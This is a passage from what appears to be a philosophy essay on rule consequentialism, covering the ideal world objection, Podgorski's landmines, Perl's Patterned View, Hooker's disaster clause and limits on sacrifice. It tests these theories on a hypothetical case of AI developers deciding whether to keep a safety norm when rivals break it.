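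Yeo's reply seems right, since an uncertain value is still a value, but a table like the one above is only as reliable as its assumptions about the companies that reject each policy. A rival that trains slightly past the agreed level after testing most of the safeguards is much less dangerous than one that tests nothing. At 25 per cent acceptance, the three quarters of the industry that reject the policy might be either kind.

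Smith has another argument that applies directly to matching, because it concerns rules that require people to act according to what others are doing. Three factories stand on a river that stays healthy if no more than one discharges its waste. Burning the waste is safe but expensive. The code requires each owner to discharge if both or neither of the others do, and to burn if exactly one does. All three owners follow this code perfectly if they all discharge and ruin the river, but also if one discharges, the other two burn and the river stays clean. So knowing that everyone accepts the code isn't enough to predict what would happen.

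The same is true of matching. Five companies that all accept it may all keep the safety norm or all break it, each because the others do. The score of 85 at full acceptance therefore depends on a guess about how likely each outcome is. If all five keeping the norm scores 100 and all five breaking it scores 0, a score of 85 corresponds to an 85 per cent chance that they all keep it.

Yeo again recommends using expected values, and suggests running experiments to see how often people end up in each pattern. He adds that people tend to resolve such situations quickly when they can communicate. For developers, the value of matching would then depend heavily on whether they can talk to one another and check what the others tell them.

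### Whose acceptance counts

Even if we knew how people who reject a rule would behave, its effects would also depend on who they are. Podgorski gives the example of a rule that the wealthiest tenth of people should donate half their income to charity. Suppose 90 per cent of people accept it. The rule could do enormous good if the poorest tenth reject it, but if the wealthiest tenth do, nobody who accepts it has to donate anything. Ridge recognised that different groups could make up the same percentage but thought this would seldom change the outcome much, which Smith finds implausible.

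The example of the safety norm supports Smith's view. Ninety per cent of people could accept the norm while the people running every leading AI developer were among the ten per cent who did not. Acceptance would then be at the rate Hooker recommends, even though none of the companies able to break the norm accepted it.

Hooker's theory partly guards against this. Hooker and Fletcher explain that he means 90 per cent of each socio-economic group in each society. This deals with Podgorski's example, because most of the wealthy would have to accept the rule. But the executives of a few AI companies are not a socio-economic group, so 90 per cent of the wealthy could accept the safety norm even if none of those executives did.

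A rule consequentialist might therefore apply the 90 per cent figure to the people in a position to break each rule. This would suit a rule against theft, which almost anyone can break, but it works less well for a rule that only five companies can break, since nine tenths of five is four and a half. If each company independently had a 90 per cent chance of accepting the norm, there would be only a 59 per cent chance that all five did (0.9⁵). The remaining 41 per cent is a serious risk where one reckless company is enough to cause a disaster.

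Even the assumption of independence is probably too optimistic. Breaking the norm gives a company an advantage, so companies whose leaders reject it will tend to take the lead. People who reject the norm could then be more common at the leading developers than in the industry as a whole, and teaching the norm more widely would not necessarily change that.

Public acceptance of the norm still matters to a developer, because voters, customers, employees and regulators can put pressure on its rivals. If most of these people accepted the norm but no other company did, a developer that held back in silence might achieve as little as the first table suggests for low acceptance. But a developer that published evidence of a breach might get a law passed or an inspection ordered, and could do far more good than the 12 points listed in the table for responding at 25 per cent. To estimate the value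 of that policy, a rule consequentialist would need at least two acceptance rates, one for the companies and one for the people who might restrain them.

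## The objection that rules are judged by worlds no one can bring about

Podgorski thinks rule consequentialism fails because it bases what a person ought to do on worlds that differ from ours in more than her own conduct. He calls this the distant world objection and regards the ideal world objection as a special case of it. Philosophers who lower the acceptance rate assume that the theory goes wrong by imagining a world that is too good. Podgorski thinks they have misdiagnosed the problem, because a world in which 90 per cent of people accept a rule is less ideal than one in which everybody does, but a single person is no more able to bring it about.

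The objection threatens one of the simplest arguments for holding back, that a developer should keep the safety norm because things would go much better if all five developers did.

### Landmines and duds

Podgorski invents imaginary devices to separate the structure of the problem from the details of war or charity. A utility landmine is indestructible and stays inert until its trigger condition is met, which may happen in only one possible world. When triggered, a goodmine releases an unimaginable quantity of good things, while a badmine releases misery and destroys the universe. Some real practices resemble mild versions of these devices. Pacifism, for example, brings its greatest benefits only if everyone adopts it.

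A dud is a landmine whose trigger lies in a world too distant for any of your actions to set it off, or to burden other people with setting it off or avoiding it. Duds come from a machine called the dud factory. Podgorski proposes three constraints on any plausible moral theory:

- You must not set off a badmine if you can avoid it without doing something even worse.
- You must not fail to set off a goodmine when doing so has no comparable moral cost.
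- What you ought to do does not, in general, depend on whether the dud factory is running or what it has produced.

To support the constraint on duds, he imagines someone who learns, while making a decision, that a dud exists. It would be bizarre for her to worry about which merely possible world the dud would have blown up in.

Now take the rule "Do a jumping jack at noon every day". Suppose that a goodmine will go off if 90 per cent of people accept the rule, and that a badmine will go off if anyone does a jumping jack at noon while fewer accept it. Hardly anyone accepts it. On Hooker's fixed-rate theory, the best code must contain the rule, since no code without it sets off the goodmine at 90 per cent acceptance. The theory therefore requires each of us to do a jumping jack at noon, and the first person to obey destroys the universe. If we replace the badmine with a second goodmine, which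 goes off only if nobody does a jumping jack today, the theory requires us to give up an enormous benefit. In both versions, no individual can set off the goodmine that puts the rule in the best code, because no individual can raise acceptance to 90 per cent.

Hooker's ideal code also requires people to prevent disasters. But Podgorski can specify that the goodmine responds only if people accept an unconditional duty to do jumping jacks, with no exception for disasters.

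Ridge's variable-rate theory counts the actual acceptance rate as only one rate among many. Podgorski imagines a goodmine that goes off at every rate above 80 per cent and a badmine that goes off only in the actual world, where acceptance is lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the goodmine adds 1,000 in value at each of the 20 whole-number rates from 81 to 100 per cent, the badmine subtracts 1,000 at the actual rate, and the rule makes no difference at the other 80 rates. The rule's average value is then (20 × 1,000 − 1,000) ÷ 101, or about 188. That is higher than the average for a harmless rule worth, say, 10, so the theory still requires the jumping jack even though it is fatal in the actual world.

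Smith's optimum-rate theory fails in the same way if the goodmine goes off at full acceptance. As with the three policies, perhaps no rules pass Parfit's test of doing best at every rate, because goodmines at different rates could favour incompatible rules.

Podgorski finds it ad hoc to reply that a moral theory need only work in normal worlds, which contain no such devices. His reason is that we don't ignore other machines when we work out what a rule would do. Suikkanen (2024), in *Act and Rule Consequentialism*, has some sympathy with the complaint that these cases are too easy to construct and that perhaps no theory could survive all of them. He still thinks they can isolate a structural fault, as trolley cases do for other theories. Salomon's example of the vindictive charities has the same structure without any devices, which suggests that the fault doesn't depend on science fiction.

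### Why giving the actual world a veto leads to collapse

A rule consequentialist could try to avoid disaster by letting an act's consequences in the actual world override everything else. For theories that judge rules by compliance, this brings back an older problem, the collapse objection. Suppose everyone complies with a rule, but on one occasion breaking it would do more good. Then the same rule with an exception for that occasion would have better consequences if everyone complied with it. If we keep adding exceptions, the rules seem to end up always requiring whatever act consequentialism requires. Rule consequentialists could then no longer explain why it is wrong to frame an innocent person when doing so saves lives.

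Podgorski gives two reasons why this argument fails against the simplest theory, which considers only full compliance. First, as Allan Gibbard and Donald Regan pointed out, a group can miss the best result even when each member does the most good she can, given what the others are doing. If a stalled car needs two people to push it and neither is pushing, neither can do any good by starting alone, though both would do better by pushing together. Second, the argument only covers situations in which everyone complies. When some people don't, the best rule for full compliance can require something very different from the act that does the most good. The simplest theory thus avoids collapse only because it ignores noncompliers, which is what the ideal world objection criticizes.

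Theories that consider many levels of compliance face a dilemma. Suppose a person is about to act in circumstances *C*, described in every detail. A theory that ignores what would happen if she followed the rule in *C* can require her to set off a badmine there.

Alternatively, the theory may count those consequences. Suppose it selects a code *S*, which requires an act in *C* that does less good than an available alternative. Compare *S*\*, which is identical except that it requires the act that does most good in *C*. Complying with *S*\* has better consequences than complying with *S* in *C* and the same consequences everywhere else, so *S*\* does better at one level of compliance and equally well at the rest. *S* therefore cannot have the best average or be best at every level. The same reasoning applies to any circumstances, so the selected code never departs from act consequentialism.

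Theories that judge rules by the results of their acceptance can avoid the collapse, because nobody could teach a population a separate exception for every situation. But these theories also required the jumping jack, both when rules were judged at 90 per cent acceptance and when their results were averaged across levels of acceptance.

### Rosen's gremlin and Kant's test

Gideon Rosen had already raised a similar objection in *Might Kantian Contractualism Be the Supreme Principle of Morality?* (2009), against Parfit's principle that everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. Rosen imagines a gremlin who will cause as much harm as he can if everybody ever accepts the same moral system, unless it is that of the Roman aristocracy under Caligula. If we judge moral systems by what would happen if everyone accepted them, the Roman system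 comes out best, and it is permissible to beat slaves. Yet people will never reach such a consensus, so the gremlin will never act. Rosen concludes that the changes needed to protect Parfit's principle from such cases would make it too complex and ad hoc to be the supreme principle of morality.

Podgorski thinks Kant's universal-law test is probably open to this objection too, though philosophers disagree about how to read the test. According to Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill, a maxim fails if its own aim would be frustrated in a world where everyone acted on it, as happens with lying promises. But suppose a device would make everyone trusting again if lying promises ever became universal. The liar's aim would then succeed in the imagined world, and her maxim would be permissible because of a device that nobody will ever set off. A Kantian could answer that a maxim fails only if universal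 adoption would *necessarily* frustrate its aim, whatever devices happen to exist. But then hardly any maxim would fail, because we can nearly always imagine a device that would let its aim succeed.

Rumbold also lists T. M. Scanlon's contractualism among the theories at risk. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. It is hard to see how to apply this test without imagining a world in which people do agree. Podgorski exempts John Rawls's theory of justice because it assesses social institutions and does not tell individuals how to act. A person can therefore consistently believe that an institution would be best for everybody and deny that this alone permits her to act as if it existed.

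### Counting only the cooperation that exists

If the problem comes from judging rules by imagined patterns of behaviour, a rule consequentialist might judge them only by real ones. Perl (2021) does this in *Solving the Ideal Worlds Problem* with his Patterned View. On this view, morality demands whatever the best set of sufficiently general rules demands. "Sufficiently general" excludes at least rules that mention particular people, such as "I may scapegoat, but nobody else may". The value of a rule is all the actual good, minus all the actual bad, that results from acts the rule classifies as right.

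In the small-town sheriff case, the rule that requires fair trials gets credit for the public trust in the courts that fair trials produce. A rule that favours scapegoating gets credit only for the lives that successful scapegoating saves. Perl assumes that the trust is worth more, so the sheriff must not frame anyone. Duds never go off, so they do not affect these sums.

Perl applies the view to one of Smith's examples, in which a river stays healthy as long as at least 90 per cent of the factories on it dispose of their waste elsewhere. If an owner reasonably believes that too many others are already discharging waste into the river, she may do so too. Perl credits a rule that permits this with the money it saves, but can't credit the opposite rule with a clean river. If enough owners keep the river clean, she must not discharge, even if her own waste would make no difference. If she can't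 tell which situation she is in, the answer depends on how often such restraint succeeds across all the rivers where owners face the same uncertainty.

Perl's position lies between act consequentialism and Hooker's theory. Perl counts the benefits of cooperation that exists, even when one person can neither create nor destroy it, but not the benefits of cooperation that will never exist. He accepts that his view becomes a kind of act consequentialism in a world of perpetual war, where no cooperative practice ever arises.

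Rumbold argued in 2024 that the Patterned View is still vulnerable. On a game show, two contestants each press a green or a red button to win money for a life-saving charity. If both press green, the charity saves many people. If both press red, it saves some, and if only one presses green, it saves nobody. All previous contestants have pressed green, so following the rule "press green" has saved a great many lives. Tonight you are a contestant, and your partner truthfully tells you that she won't press green. You should obviously press red, but the Patterned View seems to require you to press green.

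Perl could favour a conditional rule, "press green unless someone is pressing red", which gets the same credit for the past and avoids tonight's failure. Rumbold replies by supposing that years from now someone builds a badmine that goes off when anybody follows the conditional rule, and that somebody then follows it. Perl counts future effects as well as past ones, so must again favour the unconditional rule. That rule would require you to press green tonight and save nobody, because of a device that doesn't exist yet. Rumbold thinks the problem is judging an act by events the agent can't affect, whether or not those events ever happen.

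Judging rules only by what actually happens also creates difficulties. Rumbold worries that Perl's method would approve a rule permitting extramarital affairs that stay secret, because affairs do most of their harm when someone discovers them. Suikkanen reports a related objection from Richard Chappell that if people only ever did good things, a rule that also permitted terrible acts would count as one of the best, because nobody would have committed those acts.

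In his later work on question-begging objections, Perl tries to limit what gremlin cases can prove. He accepts the objection from inactive gremlins like Rosen's, because right and wrong should not vary when everyone's intentions and the actual consequences stay the same. But suppose the gremlin is active and creates a new disaster for each person who fails to embrace Caligula's morality. A theory based on actual patterns may then imply that beating slaves has become permissible, which almost everyone will confidently reject. Perl argues that this confidence is evidence against the theory only if our moral judgements can track how right and wrong would change if the facts changed, and that rule consequentialists must already deny that our judgements can do this.

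His argument for this starts with the many people who think they would be justified in crushing a stranger's toe to save a child's life. They can't say how societies that taught different rules about such sacrifices would fare, though a development economist might have evidence about it. If their judgement is still justified, that may be because it draws on their community's long experience. That experience doesn't include gremlins, so certainty about gremlins would then be like the illusion that a pencil in a glass of water is bent, which persists even for someone who knows the pencil is straight.

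This reply may protect the Patterned View from fanciful counterexamples, but it is a weaker answer to the game show, because two people failing to coordinate is within human experience. It does not help Hooker's theory, which depends on merely possible patterns and is therefore open to counterexamples involving inactive gremlins.

### Suikkanen's hybrid and the fishing village

Suikkanen gives up the claim that the ideal code directly determines right and wrong. He holds that the right act is the one with the best outcome relative to the agent. Everything that makes an outcome impartially good, such as people's well-being, also makes it good relative to her. So does her acting from a virtue, and the ideal code helps determine which character traits are virtues. A trait is a virtue only if it would benefit people generally where others shared it and is also desirable for her and those around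 her in the actual world.

Suikkanen tests his theory on a village where everyone fishes with small nets. If everybody switched to modern ships and large nets, the stocks would run out. But before anyone else switches, one fisherman could use a large net, leave enough fish for the rest and spend the extra income on helping the village. Rule consequentialism seems to forbid this. Suikkanen thinks the fisherman should use the large net, and his theory implies this because the benefit to the village outweighs whatever virtue there is in keeping to a small one. The theory also rejects the jumping jack, since a disposition to do one at noon isn't desirable when others don't share it. But it can still forbid a surgeon to kill one patient for organs that would save five, if refusing to kill has enough value relative to the surgeon.

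Some people will feel that the fisherman takes advantage of his neighbours, since there are fish to spare only because they use small nets. Suikkanen's theory could accommodate this intuition by giving more weight to virtue, but this flexibility is also a weakness. He acknowledges that the theory becomes act consequentialism if virtue gets very little weight, and rule consequentialism again if it gets a great deal.

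### A pact that two companies will not sign

Suppose the best thing the five developers could do is sign a pact, with inspections, to keep the safety norm, but two of them will never sign. Should the benefits of that pact help determine what one of the other three must do today? None of these philosophers discusses such a pact, so what follows applies their theories to it.

Suppose an analyst discovers that the pact would have been twice as valuable as everyone thought. The same two companies still refuse, and training past the agreed level is as risky as before. If we judge rules by a world in which nearly all developers accept them, the discovery could change the verdict by strengthening the case for holding back. On Podgorski's view it should change nothing, because the pact's extra value will never be realized. The universal-law test has a similar difficulty if a developer's maxim fails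 it only because of a race among all five developers that will never take place.

Podgorski's answer seems right, but it removes only one argument for holding back. The constraint on badmines applies to the developer's own training run, so if training past the level without tested safeguards might cause a catastrophe, the developer has a strong reason not to do it, whatever its rivals have signed. Also, few real pacts are certain to fail. If a pact is worth 1,000 and holding back makes it two percentage points more likely, holding back gains 20 in expected value. An act consequentialist can count this benefit because it depends on the developer's own choice. A developer's restraint may similarly make the limits that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed in late 2026 more likely to be adopted.

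Under the Patterned View, the developer should ask what restraint is achieving. If the three careful companies together are making a disaster less likely, that benefit counts in the norm's favor without any pact, and the developer must keep following the norm even if its own contribution is too small to matter. If the two reckless companies have made restraint useless, the case resembles the polluted river, and the best rule may be one that permits matching rivals.

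However, Perl does not say exactly how general a rule must be. A rule that requires companies to test dangerous products before using them would get credit for safer aircraft and medicines, so it might require the developer to hold back even where restraint in AI achieves nothing. Rumbold's game show suggests that this would be a mistake, because past successes with aircraft don't protect anyone from a reckless AI company, just as past contestants' winnings don't help tonight's players.

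Suikkanen's theory gives the unsigned pact at most an indirect role. A disposition to keep safety commitments would do great good if every developer shared it, and is probably desirable even when some don't, because customers and the public can rely on a company that has it. The disposition may well therefore count as a virtue and give the developer an extra reason to hold back, though Suikkanen doesn't say how strong such reasons are. His verdict on the fisherman offers little support for matching rivals, because one large net does no harm until others copy it, whereas training past the level endangers people immediately.

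Salomon would let the developer's critics ask "What if everyone did that?", but only to object that the developer is making an exception of itself. It is fair to ask this of someone who drops litter in a street that her neighbours keep clean, because she benefits from restraint they actually exercise. The developer would be in her position if it trained past the level while two other careful companies held back, and their restraint reduced the danger to everyone, including the developer. If those two also stopped holding back, this objection would no longer apply, but people outside the industry could still object to the added risk.

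## Rule consequentialism's duty to prevent disaster

Hooker's ideal code includes a disaster clause, which requires people to prevent disasters even if they have to break other rules to do so. Podgorski had to design his landmines to get around this clause. In more ordinary cases, it is Hooker's main defence against the charge that his theory makes people follow good rules even when the results are terrible.

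In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker gives the example of a nuclear power plant about to cause a disaster. You can get there in time to switch it off only by taking someone's car without permission. An exceptionless rule against taking other people's property would forbid this. But people would do better to accept a code that lets them break the rule to prevent a disaster, so the ideal code allows you to take the car.

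Hooker (2020) argues in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that the benefits and drawbacks of teaching rules favour a short list of familiar ones, such as those against injuring people, stealing, lying and breaking promises. Keeping any of these could occasionally lead to disaster, so it is worth teaching a further rule to prevent disaster, which overrides them. The general duty to do good for others can't override them in the same way, because if people broke their promises whenever they thought they could do more good, nobody could rely on promises.

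The disaster clause is therefore part of the code, and its benefits must justify the burden of teaching it, as with any other rule. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, contrasts it with an "escape clause" that would let people depart from the ideal code when the code itself went wrong. Suppose it were extremely burdensome to teach people to care about those who will live in the far future. The ideal code might then ignore future people. An escape clause could still protect them, but Hooker's clause could not, because the code determines what counts as a disaster.

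### Ten people overboard

In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Hooker imagines that ten people have fallen from a ship into the sea. You and nine others are on deck, and each of you could easily throw them lifejackets. You throw one, then notice that the other nine on deck are doing nothing. If everyone accepted the ideal code, each person on deck would throw one lifejacket and nobody would drown. It may therefore seem that rule consequentialism requires you to throw only one lifejacket, even though nine people will then die.

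The case resembles Singer's pond, and Hooker rejects the view that you have done enough once you have done your share. According to Hooker and Fletcher, the duties to prevent disasters and to do good can both require more than each person would have to do if everyone helped. Because people who could help are often unwilling to, a rule that requires anyone who can help to do so, up to some limit of self-sacrifice, has a higher expected value than a rule that asks only for a fair share.

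If we assume that a tenth of people never accept the code, then on average one of the ten bystanders will do nothing, and a fair-share rule would leave one person in the water. Teaching people to throw a second lifejacket is only slightly harder than teaching them to throw the first. The resulting rule applies however many others are helping, so it also requires you to throw the other nine lifejackets when nobody else throws any. A rule chosen for 90 per cent acceptance can therefore give sensible guidance when compliance is far lower.

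The duty to prevent disaster works only if one person can make up for what the others fail to do. In Portmore's climate example, nobody else makes the needed sacrifices, so yours would not prevent disaster, but a rule requiring everyone to make them would still seem to apply to you. Hooker traces this objection to David Lyons, who argued in 1965 that such a requirement would be unfair. Portmore adds that you would not have sufficient reason to comply. Parfit answered that the best rules would include one against making sacrifices that "would do no good whatever", but that rule does not excuse you if your restraint does even a little good.

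### How bad a disaster has to be

The amount of harm that justifies breaking a rule depends on the rule. In *Reasons for Rule Consequentialists*, Woodard (2022) reports Hooker's view that even a fairly small disaster can justify breaking a minor promise, while theft requires a worse one and seriously injuring innocent people a far worse one. Woollard shows why a single standard would fail. You could not break a promise to save a life if one death never counted as a disaster, but you could cut off one person's legs to save another's life if it always did. She concludes that whether an outcome is a disaster depends on the prohibition and the context, and that it is a disaster if the ideal code would permit breaking that prohibition to avoid it.

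Hooker also denies that every net loss is a disaster. If it were, people would have to break a rule whenever doing so would produce slightly more good, and the theory would collapse into act consequentialism. He says in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the duty to prevent disaster applies only when there is "a very much larger difference" in expected value. He argues in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* that if two outcomes differ only slightly in value, either both are disasters or neither is.

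Kahn (2013), in *Rule consequentialism and disasters*, defends the prevent-disaster clause against the kind of objection that Woollard sets out in detail. A demon is about to subject eight million people in London to a year of torture, and John can stop it only by lying to Harriet. John should obviously lie. He should also lie to save 7,999,999 people, and it is hard to see how one fewer victim could ever make a difference. But if it never does, we can keep subtracting victims until there are none left, and John should still lie. If it does at some point, then some number of victims is just too small to count as a disaster. Richard Arneson asks why following the code would be irrational and wrong when it leads to disaster but not when it leads to near-disaster.

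Kahn replies that the boundary is sharp and that rule consequentialists have a principled way to draw it. A situation is a disaster if and only if allowing everyone to break the rule in such situations, when nothing else would work, has a higher net value than not allowing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that permission to lie gains one unit for each person it saves from torture and loses 40 units through reduced trust. The situation is then a disaster if and only if there are at least 41 victims. Arneson's near-disasters are cases in which the general permission would do no net good, so a rule consequentialist has a reason to treat them differently from disasters. Kahn adds that every plausible moral theory needs something like a disaster clause, so even if the boundary were vague, this would not count against rule consequentialism in particular.

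Woollard thinks Kahn's example is odd, since saving even one person from a year of torture would justify an ordinary lie. But the puzzle remains if John has to cut off Harriet's finger instead of lying. Her main objection is that Kahn's version of the theory leaves out the burden of getting people to internalise the rules. People would have to learn a separate number for every combination of rule, sacrifice and context. They would also have to believe in an enormous moral difference between two almost identical cases. She compares this with trying to teach people that pain matters differently on Tuesdays. Hooker's ideal code, which takes this burden into account, would therefore probably contain no exact boundary.

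She thinks that in the cases in between, breaking the rule is neither definitely permissible nor definitely forbidden. The code can still guide how people react. For example, it might be inappropriate to blame John whatever he did, but appropriate for him to feel a certain kind of regret.

Woollard is unsure whether a rule consequentialist may argue this way. If people find a boundary hard to accept because it seems morally arbitrary, then a moral judgement is helping to select the code that is supposed to determine which moral judgements are correct. She suggests treating the problem as incoherence in the code instead. Her point about how many thresholds people would have to memorise avoids this difficulty, and it may be enough on its own to defeat Kahn's claim.

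She also considers the 70 mph speed limit on British motorways, which is somewhat arbitrary but useful. An exact limit helps drivers avoid driving dangerously and makes penalties fairer. A precise number would not bring these benefits in the case of demons who torture Londoners, since few people face that decision. This suggests that the ideal code might contain sharp boundaries where the same kind of decision comes up often and people are tempted to judge it in their own favour.

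### The limit on sacrifice

Innocent people are starving, which is a disaster, and donations could save some of them. An unlimited duty to prevent disasters would therefore seem to require people to keep giving until they were poor themselves. Hooker answers that such a duty would be too burdensome to teach. People naturally care far more about themselves and those close to them than about strangers, so each increase in what the rule demands is harder to instil than the last. At some point, the burden of teaching a more demanding rule outweighs the extra good it would do.

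Hooker limits the sacrifice that the code can require of someone over her whole life. If we considered each donation separately, the next one would nearly always seem worth making, because the donor's loss is small compared with a stranger's life. Hooker instead adds her sacrifices together. Once the total is significant, she may give more but doesn't have to. He leaves "significant" vague on purpose, because a precise limit would not suit the range of situations people face. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* he makes one exception. The code can require someone to give up her life if that is necessary to save the world, or even "some significant proportion of humanity".

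Robert Noggle objected in 2009 that a limit of this kind has an ugly consequence. Suppose Alice has already given as much as the code can require, and then passes a child drowning in a shallow pond. She could save him and only get her clothes muddy, but Hooker's theory seems to allow her to walk on. Hooker concedes that any limit can look mean, but he does not see how morality could limit its demands without allowing people to refuse at some point.

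Woollard thinks recognising two duties to help avoids Noggle's objection. One requires regular contributions to continuing needs such as famine relief. The other requires substantial sacrifices from someone who is personally involved in a crisis. Personal involvement depends on factors such as whether she is nearby, has encountered the victim or is the only person who can help. Even if Alice has fully met the first duty, she still has to save the child. The second duty doesn't take over her life, because most people seldom or never face such a crisis.

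This seems a better account of Alice's case than Hooker's, though Woollard allows that someone who keeps running into emergencies may eventually say that she has sacrificed enough. The people on deck are all close to the victims, but none of them is the only possible rescuer until the others refuse. If being the only person willing to help matters in the same way as being the only person able to, other people's noncompliance can turn an ordinary duty to help into a much more demanding one.

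### When the disaster is extinction

The argument from teaching costs works only if those costs can eventually exceed the benefits. In *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up*, Kaczmarek (2016) argues that they cannot when the benefit is a lower risk of human extinction. He supposes that at least 10¹⁶ people could live in the future if humanity survives. Reducing the probability of extinction by 0.00001, or a thousandth of a percentage point, then saves an expected 10¹⁶ × 0.00001 = 10¹¹ (100 billion) lives, more than ten times the number of people alive today. It is hard to imagine teaching costs that would outweigh that benefit.

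Hooker's exception for saving much of humanity doesn't settle the matter. He seems to have in mind a rare emergency in which one person's death would avert a catastrophe. But the risk of extinction may last for generations, and nearly everyone might be able to reduce it very slightly. If such a small reduction is enough for the exception to apply, the exception is no longer limited to rare emergencies.

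The calculation assumes that it is good for additional happy people to exist, which some philosophers deny. For them, Kaczmarek suggests replacing extinction in the calculation with what Tim Mulgan calls a broken world, where resources can't meet everyone's basic needs and each generation is worse off than the last. He also considers the objection that nobody could learn a rule that required such complicated forecasts. He thinks institutions should make the forecasts, and individuals need only internalise a general rule in favour of reducing the risk.

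Kaczmarek nevertheless finds the result less troubling than it looks. He distinguishes direct ways of reducing a risk, such as sending inspectors to nuclear facilities, from indirect ways, such as feeding and clothing a country's poorest people, which might also make its region more stable. He argues that removing lasting global harms such as hunger greatly improves humanity's chances of long-term survival. Much of what the duty demands would therefore also benefit people who are alive now, and we could expect life to improve for the population as a whole.

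That may reassure people who fear that an unlimited duty would sacrifice the present to the future, but it is less reassuring to the person who has to make the sacrifices, since the benefits go mostly to others. The argument also depends on indirect methods working. The philosopher Hilary Greaves suggested to Kaczmarek that faster development might bring dangerous technologies sooner. He replied that the danger from a new technology depends more on how people manage its arrival than on when it arrives, and that a world without hunger would be better prepared. But he admitted that we know very little about how particular interventions will affect the far future.

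### Doing more, and breaking the norm

Hooker wrote the disaster clause for individuals, so applying it to the developer whose two rivals have broken the safety norm takes some inference. The clause might require the developer to make an extra effort to prevent a catastrophe, or it might require or permit the developer to break the norm too, and each reading needs a separate argument.

The lifejacket case supports the extra effort. Suppose the five companies ought to share the work of developing and testing safeguards, and two of them stop contributing. Doing its fifth doesn't excuse the developer from doing more if it could still make a catastrophe substantially less likely. It might have to pay for additional research, give its safeguards to the other companies or warn the public about the breach. If few other organisations know what its rivals have done, its duty could be stronger on Woollard's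 account, because few others can help. This supports both holding back and responding to the breach, rather than only holding back.

The limit on sacrifice is hard to apply to a company because its losses fall on investors, employees and executives, some of whom may lose far more than others. But a company can give up a lot of revenue before any of these people has made what Hooker would call a significant sacrifice over a lifetime. If extinction is a real possibility and Kaczmarek is right, there may be no limit.

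Breaking the safety norm is much harder to justify. In the nuclear example, losing the car you take is obviously a smaller harm than the disaster you prevent. But the safety norm exists to prevent the same kind of disaster that the developer would be trying to prevent by breaking it. Training past the agreed level without tested safeguards could itself cause the catastrophe, and the victims would include people who had no part in the race. On Hooker's scale, that puts the norm closer to the rule against seriously harming innocent people than to the rule against breaking small promises.

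A rival's breach doesn't meet this higher threshold just by making a catastrophe more likely. The developer would need good evidence that the total risk would be much lower if it broke the norm too, and that no lawful alternative would do as well. Where every option might end in disaster, Hooker and Fletcher interpret the clause as requiring people to prevent the bigger disaster. Whether joining a race could reduce the total risk is partly an empirical question, but a policy of matching rivals lets the developer break the norm as soon as a rival does, whatever effect a second breach would have.

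Kaczmarek's figures make the threshold difficult to apply. If reducing the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point is worth 100 billion lives, almost any estimate that breaking the norm would lower that risk implies a "very much larger" difference in expected value. The clause would then require the developer to follow its best guess, however slight the predicted difference, much as act consequentialism would. An equally slight difference in the other direction would make breaking the norm a terrible wrong, and nobody can estimate these probabilities so precisely.

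Rule consequentialists can respond by asking what would happen if developers in general accepted such a permission. Hooker warns that bias towards themselves can lead people to underestimate the size and probability of the harm they might do to others. A company that would profit from breaking the norm is especially likely to make this mistake. Suppose each of five companies independently had a 20 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it could make the world safer by training past the level. The chance that at least one would reach that wrong conclusion is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

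That is a reason for the ideal code to make the exception very narrow, for example by requiring evidence that people outside the company could check. It may also be a reason to make the exception precise. Developers face the same decision with each new generation of models and have strong incentives to judge it in their own favour. A precise rule would therefore have the same advantages here as a speed limit, advantages that Woollard found missing in the case of the tortured Londoners.

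## What rules would the best code contain for dealing with rule-breakers?

The disaster clause covers when a developer may break the safety norm. The ideal code would also need rules for dealing with companies that have already broken it. Rule consequentialists can't find those rules by imagining full compliance, because under that test plain pacifism ranks equal with Parfit's murderous variant of it.

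Podgorski considers three ways to break the tie. The first is to require an act only when all the tied rules require it. But those rules disagree about what to do after the first attack, so people would then have no guidance. The second, Hooker's own, is to choose the rule closest to conventional morality, which works only if conventional morality is decent. If a society's customs favoured a massacre after any act of violence, the massacre would be obligatory. The third is to choose whichever tied rule would do the most good in the present circumstances. Since somebody has nearly always broken the ideal rules already, the theory would collapse into act consequentialism, which requires whatever act has the best consequences.

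Assuming that only some people accept the rule breaks the tie more simply. Suppose 900 people in a town of 1,000 accept a rule about violence, and ten of the others each attack someone. Plain pacifism leaves ten victims undefended, a rule allowing proportionate defence saves some of them, and the murderous rule leads 900 people to kill. Philosophers who disagree about the right acceptance rate could still agree on this ranking if they assume that a few people are violent. Responses that are all fairly reasonable, such as warning a rule-breaker, exposing him or refusing to deal with him, are harder to rank.

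### Rules that depend on what others do

Some rules tell people to act differently depending on how many others are doing their part. Smith suggests that Hooker needs rules of this kind, because he says that rule consequentialism must not demand sacrifices for people who could follow the same rule but won't. She formulates three for cases where people can produce some public good together:

- If so many people are failing to contribute that your contribution would not secure the good, don't contribute at a cost to yourself.
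- If your contribution is necessary and sufficient to secure the good, contribute.
- If others are already contributing enough, don't contribute at a cost to yourself.

Like Brandt, Hooker rejects the third rule because people would too easily believe that others were already doing enough. Smith replies that sometimes others are clearly doing enough. Brandt's worry seems to apply to the first rule too, because a developer that is losing customers to a reckless rival will easily believe that its own restraint has become pointless.

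Rules that depend on how many others comply also take effort to teach. Hooker and Fletcher imagine a code with a different instruction for each percentage of people who accept good rules, which would be far too much for anyone to learn. With five developers, each would have only five cases to remember, since between zero and four of its rivals could be breaking the rules. The difficulty is finding out how many are.

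Smith's three rules also don't cover what to do to people who fail to contribute. Her example of the three factories showed that everyone can follow such rules perfectly and still ruin the river. She suggests that a theory of Donald Regan's may avoid this second problem.

### Joining whoever else is cooperating

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) uses an example in which two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button. The numbers give the value of the outcome for everyone.

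| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

If neither person pushes, they get 6 instead of the 10 they would get if both pushed, yet neither has acted wrongly under act utilitarianism, as with the two people and the stalled car. A rule to always push avoids that result, but following it when the other person won't push gives 0.

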